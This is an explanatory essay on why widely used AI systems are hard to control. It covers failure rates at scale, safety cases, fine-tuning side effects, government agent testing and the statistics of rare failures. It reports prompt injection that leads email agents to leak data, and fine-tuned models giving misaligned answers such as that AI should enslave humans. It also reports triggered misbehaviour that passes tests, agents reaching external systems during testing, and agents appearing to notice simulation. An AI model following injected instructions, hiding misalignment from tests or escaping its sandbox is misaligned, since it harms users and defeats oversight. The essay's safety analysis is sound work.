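# Why AI systems become harder to control as they are used by more people, for more purposes and in more settings

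## What control means for an AI system used by millions

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers messages written in ordinary language. It runs on a general-purpose model, which is an AI model that can do many kinds of task. In the same minute, one model may draft a letter for a tenant in Lagos and correct a student's computer program in Leeds. Other organisations also build on such models. A bank may offer its customers a chatbot that runs on a model it rents from OpenAI or a rival. The bank is then a deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on a model, often one that another company made.

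The makers of an AI system used by millions control it to the extent that they can predict what it will do, prevent the harms they have specified, notice when it fails, and correct it. Their control can be incomplete without the "loss of control" often discussed in writing on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by independent experts with advisers from more than 30 countries, reserves that phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice is not such a case, but its makers' control has gaps if they did not foresee the advice, do not hear about it, and cannot tell whether a repair will hold. These gaps make it hard to provide safety assurance, which is the evidence and argument that would justify confidence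 that a system will not cause specified harms.

Growth in use means that more people use a model, for more purposes and in more settings, even if the model itself has not changed. This is different from growth in model size, where for years developers made models more capable by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. A developer can freeze a model in March and find it serving twice as many people in September, some of them in countries and trades that the developer never considered. In practice the two kinds of growth go together because more capable models attract more users, but the difficulties of wide use would remain even if models stopped growing.

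Harm can also be intended or unintended. In a malfunction, the user wants something legitimate and the system supplies invented facts, faulty code or bad advice. In misuse, the user wants to cause harm, for instance with a convincing scam, and the system helps. Malfunctions increase roughly in step with ordinary use, but misuse grows less evenly, because one person who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards (the measures that prevent or limit harmful output) can send it a thousand times and share it with others.

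### How a model acquires its behaviour

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, and another programmer can read them. Nobody writes the rules of a general-purpose model. Its developers set up a process that produces them, in stages that often overlap:

1. Developers collect a vast body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful content.
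2. They build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number that engineers call a weight. For a language model, the network takes in a stretch of text and computes a guess at the next word. An algorithm compares the guess with the word that really came next and adjusts the weights slightly, so that a similar guess would be better next time. This "pre-training" runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more.
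3. The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In "post-training" developers give it examples of good answers, and then reward outputs that people prefer, or that a program can confirm as correct, and penalise the rest. Training to refuse harmful requests belongs here.
4. Developers join the model to a chat window, web search, filters and other software. The whole is a system, of which the model is one part: GPT-5 is a model, ChatGPT a system.

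Training an AI model produces billions or trillions of numbers. None of them is a rule against recommending a certain drug to a child. Whether the assistant recommends it depends on how all the numbers combine when it processes a particular message.

Pre-training also rewards a good guess at the next word, which is slightly different from the accurate and useful answers that developers want. Bengio and colleagues count this mismatch among the main gaps in scientific understanding, along with the fact that later safety training may not hold for every kind of input. Developers correct a model's behaviour by training it further, but this can also change behaviour they meant to leave alone. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such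 as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

### What ordinary safety engineering relies on

A hospital infusion pump has a fixed function, which is to deliver a drug at a set rate. It operates in a known environment, on a ward with trained staff and within a certain range of temperatures and voltages. Its design is also readable, so an engineer with the drawings and code can list the ways the pump might fail, test for them, and trace a fault to a part. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and these three properties make that possible. A general-purpose AI model has none of them, and Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust,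 quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Older kinds of AI also learned from data but were easier to assess, so learning from data cannot be the whole explanation. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, take their cases from policing, where forces have long used narrow AI, meaning tools for one task, such as matching two photographs of a face or estimating the chance that someone will reoffend. The inner workings of these tools are also hard to read. But the developer fixed the task before training began, and labelled examples defined the right answers. Anyone with the data could therefore count the errors, compare them across ethnic groups or ages, and learn something about the same kind of tool in another police force. Relins and Birks do not claim that this made the tools safe, and narrow AI in criminal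 justice has had some notorious failures, but those failures could be counted. It therefore seems tolerable for a tool's inner workings to be hard to read as long as its task stays the same.

### Opacity, open-ended use and varied settings

The uses of a general-purpose model change, and so do the settings in which it is used. This creates three difficulties, each serious on its own and worse when combined with the others.

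Opacity means nobody can reliably say how a given input led to a given output. A model spreads what it has learned across many units, and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, still depends on large simplifying assumptions.

When use is open-ended, the model will attempt any task a person can put into words. Relins and Birks observe that a deployer can add another application just by writing a prompt. Individual users also try more kinds of task over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 kinds of task and followed a sample of new accounts. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds tried is cumulative, so it can only rise, but the increase does mean that a description of what people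 do in their first month is soon out of date.

The settings in which people use an AI system differ in who is asking, where, in what language, and what happens to the answer. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it, and that messages involving images and other media make up 7.8% of the total worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. These figures come from accounts that individuals manage, so they leave out the products that deployers build. They also don't show how the answers are used. Relins and Birks give the example of a supervisor who relies on a machine-written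 summary of an incident report, seemingly just a clerical convenience, to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

Open-ended use is harder to manage when people don't understand a model well enough to predict how it will behave in untested cases. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate how it will respond to a lorry that has never crossed it. Without an equivalent theory of the model, good performance at summarising contracts is only weak evidence that it will give good advice on medicines, so each use needs its own evidence.

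Explaining an error also requires a standard for what counts as one, and free-form answers to unrestricted questions often have no agreed standard. Even specialists disagree about which answers are acceptable. When OpenAI had clinicians judge this for answers in conversations about mental health, they agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

Varied settings then multiply the work. If people used the system for the 53 kinds of task in 50 languages and across four age groups, there would be 10,600 combinations, even before counting differences in wording. If developers could read the model's internal workings, they might be able to show that most of these differences do not matter. As things are, a safeguard can work in English and fail in a language that was scarce in the training data, and the developer cannot be sure that a fix for one such language will help with the next.

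Different organisations also know different parts of the problem. A police force that uses a proprietary model over the internet has no access to the model's internals, while the company that does may know little about the force, its forms and its supervisors. Many products run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it, in settings whose operators have no contact with each other.

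Relins and Birks conclude that each deployment has to generate its own evidence, and that police forces should pause operational use until methods for doing so exist. They call the necessary evaluation work feasible and make it the condition for ending the pause, although parts of their paper read as if measurement were hopeless. Their argument is stronger as a claim about how well results transfer between deployments. Someone who names one harm in one product can go some way towards measuring it, but the result does not apply far beyond that product.

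### A billion messages a day

Imagine an assistant that answers one billion messages a day. Its failure rate is the share of messages on which it does some specified harmful thing, and suppose that this is one in a million. The expected number of failures is the number of messages times the failure rate:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day

That is about 365,000 failures a year. In a pilot project with 10,000 messages a day, the same model with the same failure rate would fail about once in 100 days, so the team could easily run the pilot for two months without seeing a failure. How little a clean test record proves about rare failures is a separate problem.

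If each message carries a one-in-a-million risk of a bad answer, a billion messages will produce about 1,000 of them. As use grows, so does the total harm, and so does the work of finding the bad answers and fixing what caused them. The risk to an individual user stays the same, and we do not usually call a medicine more dangerous because more people take it. Some developers would add that wide use makes systems safer because it reveals faults.

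The objection also assumes that the failure rate stays where it was. A failure rate is an average over the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that users actually send, with the frequency of each kind. If a share w₁ of messages is of a kind on which the model fails at rate f₁, a share w₂ of a kind on which it fails at rate f₂, and so on, then

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose an AI assistant handles a billion messages a day and fails on one in a million of them, or 1,000 a day. Then people start using it in a new setting that comes to supply 1% of its messages, and it fails on one in 10,000 there. If its failure rate elsewhere stays the same, the overall rate rises to 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001, or just under two in a million. The assistant now fails 1,990 times a day, although neither the total number of messages nor the model's weights have changed.

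A billion messages a day is a modest assumption. According to CTV News, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had passed one billion active users. Two months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a collective figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. The message counts are older and second-hand. Voronoi, a data graphics site, cites an OpenAI study that counted about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in mid-2025, and Feedough, a business site, gives 3 billion a day across all products as of August 2025. The present number is probably higher because many users have joined since.

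At this scale, even rare kinds of user form large groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of the people active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 0.07% is approximately 490,000 people, which implies 700 million weekly users. If the percentage still holds, the number would be 840,000 among 1.2 billion users.

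The estimate is shaky because, as OpenAI explains, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a condition affects one person in 10,000. It is also an estimate of users in crisis, not of model failures, and many of these users may have received a careful answer.

In a separate test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated grader rated an updated version of GPT-5 as meeting the company's standards in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. The remaining 8% can't be applied to the 490,000 people, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For real traffic, OpenAI estimated that substandard responses in challenging conversations of this kind had fallen by 65%, but it did not report the starting level, so nobody outside the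 company can work out how many remained.

That missing number matters because failures may be concentrated among people who show such signs. Suppose these people send 0.01% of the imagined assistant's messages, which is 100,000 a day, and receive all 1,000 of its daily failures. The assistant then fails them once in every 100 messages, while its overall failure rate is still one in a million.

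## Stating what must be safe when one model serves many products

Because an overall failure rate can hide a much higher one among some users, nobody can test the statement "the assistant is safe" until someone adds the missing details. A safety claim supplies them: it states that a named system, in a named use, keeps a named harm below a stated level. For the imagined assistant with a billion messages a day, one such claim might read:

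> When adults write in English about over-the-counter painkillers, Release 12, with the instructions and filters it had on 1 March, recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet in fewer than one in 100,000 messages.

A pharmacist with a large enough sample of those messages could show this to be false, which is the point of writing it down.

The choice of which messages to count matters as much as the failure rate allowed. Suppose painkillers come up in one message in 1,000, or a million a day. If the assistant fails as often as the claim allows, it recommends ten overdoses a day, a rate of one in 100,000. A developer who divided by all messages could report one in 100 million, and the assistant would look a thousand times safer even though its answers were the same. The harm needs to be defined just as carefully. A parent who asks about a feverish toddler is also an adult writing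 in English, and the claim doesn't specify whether the adult's or the child's maximum dose applies.

No measurement can settle whether ten overdoses a day are tolerable. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often fall back on arguing that the AI system is no worse than the people or older software now doing the job. That is a reasonable place to start when there is no agreed threshold, although they point out that many of those baselines were never formally certified either.

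### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the developer asks the assistant 2,000 questions about painkillers before release and then announces, "We have seen no failures." This describes only what people noticed. It would also be true if nobody had tested the system, or if the graders had overlooked a dangerous answer.

An assistant passes a test suite by reaching a pass mark on a fixed set of questions. If the pass mark is 99%, it can pass while giving dangerous answers to 1% of the questions. Even when the checks are strict, a pass can mean less than it seems to. Computers can check program code automatically, but Relins and Birks cite an experiment in which much of the AI-written code that passed such checks was still unfit for use.

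"The assistant will not fail in use" is a prediction about messages that people have yet to write. Taken literally, it means no failures among a million painkiller questions a day, so a careful developer would state a failure rate instead. To support the prediction with the test result, the developer has to show that the 2,000 test questions resemble the real ones and that there are enough of them. If failures are rare, the number needed is very large.

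The claim that an assistant cannot fail covers every possible message, including those written to make it fail. A single failure disproves the claim, and no amount of testing can prove it, though the system's design sometimes can. For example, an assistant with no access to email cannot forward anyone's emails. Developers can make claims like this about actions that the surrounding software rules out, but hardly ever about what the model will write.

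A developer can therefore report a test result accurately and still mislead people who take it for a prediction.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers use safety cases, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines as reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in a stated setting. In many industries, a regulator reads the safety case before approving the product.

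Lee and colleagues describe a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as the one about painkillers. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, for instance that pharmacists graded a random sample of last month's answers and found no overdose. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, it would be roughly that the sample was random, so the other answers were probably similar; that the pharmacists catch nearly every overdose; and that next month's questions will be like last month's. Each step is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. To support the second, the developer might slip known bad answers into the sample and count how many the pharmacists find. The third step is the weak one if the product's uses keep changing.

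Safety engineers developed their methods for machines with a stated purpose. In a fault tree analysis of a syringe pump, they start with a hazard, such as the wrong dosage rate, and work down to its possible causes, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start with the parts and work up to the hazards. They then change the design until no single fault can produce the hazard. These methods require a list of parts and a description of what the machine is for.

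A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and it can change after release. Lee and colleagues write that its developers discover its capabilities after training, whereas an aircraft designer specifies them before construction. If users find in June that a painkiller assistant is also good at interpreting blood tests, the safety case written in March does not cover that use. A company that rents a model may also find that the provider has updated it, so that its safety case describes a system that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues propose a safety case that developers keep revising as test results and monitoring data come in, and they illustrate it with an AI tool that evaluates tenders for a government. This deals well with announced updates, but developers can add a new use only after someone notices it.

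In the car industry, engineers may assess a component that will go into many different products as a "safety element out of context", meaning apart from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor. A car maker might fit a motor to each wheel or a single motor to the rear axle, and the analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more work than assessing one actual car. A language model can be built into products in far more ways than a motor can.

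### One model as public assistant, triage aid and email agent

In this example, one model serves three products: the public assistant, a tool that helps emergency department nurses decide which patients to treat first, and an agent that handles a user's email. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out actions. The levels below are invented.

| Product | Example of a safety claim | Evidence needed |
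|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Recommends more than the maximum dose in fewer than 1 in 100,000 messages about painkillers | Pharmacists' grades for a random sample of real messages |
| Hospital triage aid | Underrates the urgency of fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients who need immediate care | The hospital's past records, then a trial with its own nurses at work |
| Email agent | Sends private information to someone the user did not choose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | Complete runs in realistic mailboxes, some with malicious instructions planted in them |

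Most of the differences begin with the system instructions, the text that the deployer places ahead of every conversation. The hospital might instruct the model to read a nurse's notes and return one of five levels of urgency. The hospital can then count errors, much as with older single-purpose tools, by having senior clinicians assign their own levels to the same patients and comparing the results. But instructions do not guarantee that the model will do only this task. A nurse in a hurry may type a question about drug doses into the same box, and the model will probably answer. The hospital then needs either software that blocks such questions or a second safety claim, about doses, with its own evidence.

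The safety claim also depends on who uses the aid. Nurses are trained and can see the patient, so they will catch some of its mistakes, and the hospital may want to count only those they miss. That number will vary over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people rely on a system more than its record warrants. Months of good answers widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. They propose this as a concept and don't estimate the size of the gap. If they are right, a trial in the aid's first two weeks will overstate how well nurses will catch its mistakes a year later. Such a trial would also include too few cases. At the claimed limit, a hospital with 20 patients a day who need immediate care would see one underrated patient every 50 days.

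For the email agent, the tools matter most. A reader can ignore a wrong answer from the public assistant, but the user cannot take back information that the agent has emailed to the wrong person. Anyone who knows the user's address can also send text to the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them because it does not reliably separate instructions from information. So the safety claim has to cover attacks by strangers as well as the user's own requests.

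Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the model propose actions while separate software decides whether to permit them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, and riskier ones would need a person's confirmation or an independent check. If, for example, ordinary code blocks every message to an address that the user has not approved, engineers can inspect that code, and the deployer can reasonably say that the agent cannot write to strangers. But the deployer can still only estimate how often the agent will send the wrong attachment to an approved colleague.

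If an agent has memory, a claim about its safety has to cover a longer period. An agent that keeps notes between sessions might store a false instruction from an email on Monday and act on it on Friday, when the email is no longer in its context. Tests that start each task with an empty memory can't detect this. The safety claim for such an agent, and at least some of the tests, should cover weeks of continuous use.

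Researchers can test a model with less effort by describing a situation and asking what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a typical question of this kind with the raw input that an agent at work might receive. The question spells out the moral choice in a few tidy sentences and asks for a yes or no. In the raw input, the relevant fact is one remark in a cheerful email, among messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and office gossip, and nothing marks it as a choice. An agent can also take many steps, each of which changes what it sees next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that whether answers predict behaviour is still an open empirical question. Until researchers settle it, a deployer can use such answers to decide what to test but should not treat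 them as evidence about the agent.

### Is safety ever a property of the model?

If the claim varies this much between products, it is unclear what a developer learns by testing the model alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered this question in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails, including harmless marketing. Similarly, a model has no way to determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

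Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, defend against phishing. They would keep red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, but mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would also have outsiders do it, because developers have little incentive to show that their products are useful to criminals.

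The argument is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns misuse that doesn't break the model's safeguards, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They agree that it makes sense to study models for wrong answers to legal, medical or election questions. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their exceptions once included sexual images of adults who have not consented, but they removed these after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone has consented. They added that many developers refuse all nude images anyway and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. A general assistant loses little by refusing nudes but would be ruined by refusing to write emails, so in practice the decision often depends on how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent.

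Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This is surely right, but it doesn't explain how to tell which measures belong where. Developers' practice suggests one answer. Google DeepMind and OpenAI test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. If skilled testers try hard and still can't get a model to do something, a product built on it probably can't do it either, unless the deployer adds the ability through tools or further training. One negative result is therefore useful to thousands of deployers. Test results on a model's tendencies carry over less well, because the same model may behave differently with other instructions or with access to an inbox.

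Capability tests have also led to decisions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the international report, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had written the year before that the main obstacles to making such weapons were getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, and they may still be right. But the companies had to decide before they could know who would use the models, and they could test only the models themselves. The same is true for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can't monitor its use or close a user's account, so the last opportunity to act on test results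 is before release.

Relins and Birks also treat the model as what should be examined, because they think its dispositions carry over into every product that uses it. Some do, but deployers can change them, sometimes by accident.

### What a deployer's own training can change

Many deployers fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples so that it does one job better. Betley, Warncke and colleagues tested how far the effects of fine-tuning can spread. They first reported the phenomenon in February 2025 and published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security flaw and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks that it had not seen in training.

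They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others included violent advice. A second model graded each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what its makers and users want. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

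Their control experiments help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class on security. The examples differed in the assistant's apparent intent, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a coding habit, roughly to be the sort of assistant that harms people without telling them. The researchers also trained a separate group of models to comply with harmful requests. Those models did comply, but they did not show the same broad change. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a deployer who checked only for refusals might have found nothing wrong.

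Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but not in most of the 12 open-weight models they tested. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing that they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

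The two teams disagree about whether stopping training early is an adequate remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the skill; in the other two it would have kept 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues, working with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, saw the coding skill still improving while misalignment grew, and doubted that stopping early would be enough. Both may be right about the models they used. Early stopping also requires the deployer to save copies of the model during training and test each one for broad misbehaviour, even though the deployer fine-tuned it for a single task. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save copies of GPT-4o, so they made the adjustments in each training step much smaller,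 which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

The effect is also hard to measure. Schreiber and Goldstein had found larger models more susceptible, but in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data, susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relation to model size. The reported rate also depends on the grader, the threshold and the questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the training answers. The size of the effect in any particular product is therefore unknown until someone measures it there.

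Even a good test can miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies, including mixing harmless examples into the training data, and found that the treated models could pass standard tests but misbehave when something in the context acted as a trigger. The format of the reply can also matter. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code when they asked for replies formatted as a Python string or a JSON file, which are closer to the code in its training data. A deployer whose product requires a fixed reply format should run its safety tests in that format.

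Even ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on medical data, can make a model worse at declining requests it should decline. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they came from. The smaller one scored 4.50 for safety against 5.60 for its original, and the larger one 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe. Such scores should be interpreted with some caution. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the choice of test and grader, and that automated graders were unreliable when a fine-tuned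 model replied with nonsense. It recommends deciding which skill the deployer wants before measuring how much safety is lost in gaining it.

For the triage aid, this means that the developer's test results no longer describe the hospital's copy of the model once the hospital has fine-tuned it. The hospital can still use those results as a baseline by repeating the developer's tests and comparing. But it has to repeat the broad tests too, including those that seem unrelated to triage.

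### What governments learned from testing agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), posted in January, describes how government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, together with the European Commission, tried out ways of testing agents. One strand of the work covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The aim was to improve the testing methods, and the report does not name the models.

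To test for fraud and data leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but had a planted instruction, in a file or web page the agent had to read, to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password. The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other about 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversations without tools, the highest pass rates reached about 99%.

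The better agent did not necessarily do harm in the other 54% of tasks. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request, and in the easily mishandled tasks it could fail because it did not manage to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks broke down in execution. A safety claim about leaks would have to separate these outcomes, because an email agent that fails to send anything has not leaked a password. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results for each kind of scenario instead of one overall rate. They also caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks, that each agent attempted each task only once, and that a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

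Graders also had trouble judging harm. People disagreed about borderline tasks, such as whether sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name was a leak, and annotators sometimes judged the same run differently. Two language models used as judges disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. One judge noted that an agent had started on a harmful task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal. A pass from such a judge is weak evidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 tasks.

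The cybersecurity strand measured ability, using puzzles in which an agent has to break into a practice computer. Each agent tried each puzzle ten times. On one set of 79 puzzles, one agent solved 39 in some attempts but not in others, and the second did the same with 45. Results for about half of the puzzles therefore had to be described as a success rate over repeated attempts, rather than as solved or unsolved. One agent also did worse when the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while the other hardly changed, so a claim about a named system should also record its settings.

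The fraud and leakage tests used only simulated tools, so no agent could send real money or data. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which agents being tested reached external systems. Simulation avoids that danger but makes the evidence less realistic. For example, a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept the site's usual commands, and agents kept trying to use them. In English alone, the testers noticed at least seven runs in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and some agents carried out a harmful task while advising against doing it in the real world.

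## What a clean test record proves about rare failures

The developer in the painkiller example asked the assistant 2,000 questions before release and saw no dangerous answers. The safety claim is that the assistant recommends an overdose in at most one in 100,000 messages. An assistant that did so once in 1,000 messages, 100 times the claimed limit, would still have about a 14% chance of answering all 2,000 questions without recommending an overdose.

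The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose the assistant fails at a rate p, the test questions are a random sample of real ones, and no answer affects another. Each answer is then safe with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. It reaches 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

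p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n after n clean tests, because a system with any higher rate would produce that record less than 5% of the time. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

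For the painkiller test, the bound is 3/2,000, or one in 667. Supporting the claim of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 questions without an overdose. If the run contains a single overdose, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and supporting the same claim would take 474,000 questions.

For the whole assistant, with its billion messages a day, the numbers are:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
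|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 1,500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Three billion tests equal three days of the assistant's entire traffic, and somebody has to check every answer. In general, to show that a system fails less than once in a given period, testers need to check about three times as many messages as it handles in that period and find no failures.

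The 30,000 failures are an upper bound, and a perfect assistant would also pass all 100,000 tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. If a developer tests for 50 harms and adds up the 50 upper bounds, the total will probably be far too high.

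### Expected failures and the chance of a failure

At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures in a million messages is one. That is an average over many batches of a million, and a particular batch may contain none. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

A developer who ran a million tests on this system would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures, a 37% chance of seeing exactly one, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. Even if the tests found no failures, the system would fail about 1,000 times a day in use.

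Across a billion messages, at least one failure is practically certain, whether the system fails 1,000 times a day or 2,000. Only the expected number of failures distinguishes the two cases.

The chance of a failure matters more when the failure would be catastrophic. Regulators ask that critical equipment on airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft contains many critical systems, so they did not think the requirement unreasonable, but they worried that nobody could show that software met it.

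### What engineers found with aircraft and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers who ran one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

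Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, removing a program's first six bugs cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where 12 times as much running time made the mean time to failure only 3.6 times as long.

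The other shortcut was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Testers could measure how often versions fail together, but for an ultra-reliable system this would take as long as testing it directly. A developer who uses a second AI model to check the first has the same problem, and can't simply multiply the two failure rates without evidence that the models miss different things.

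Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free period says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion of the system, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure,

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

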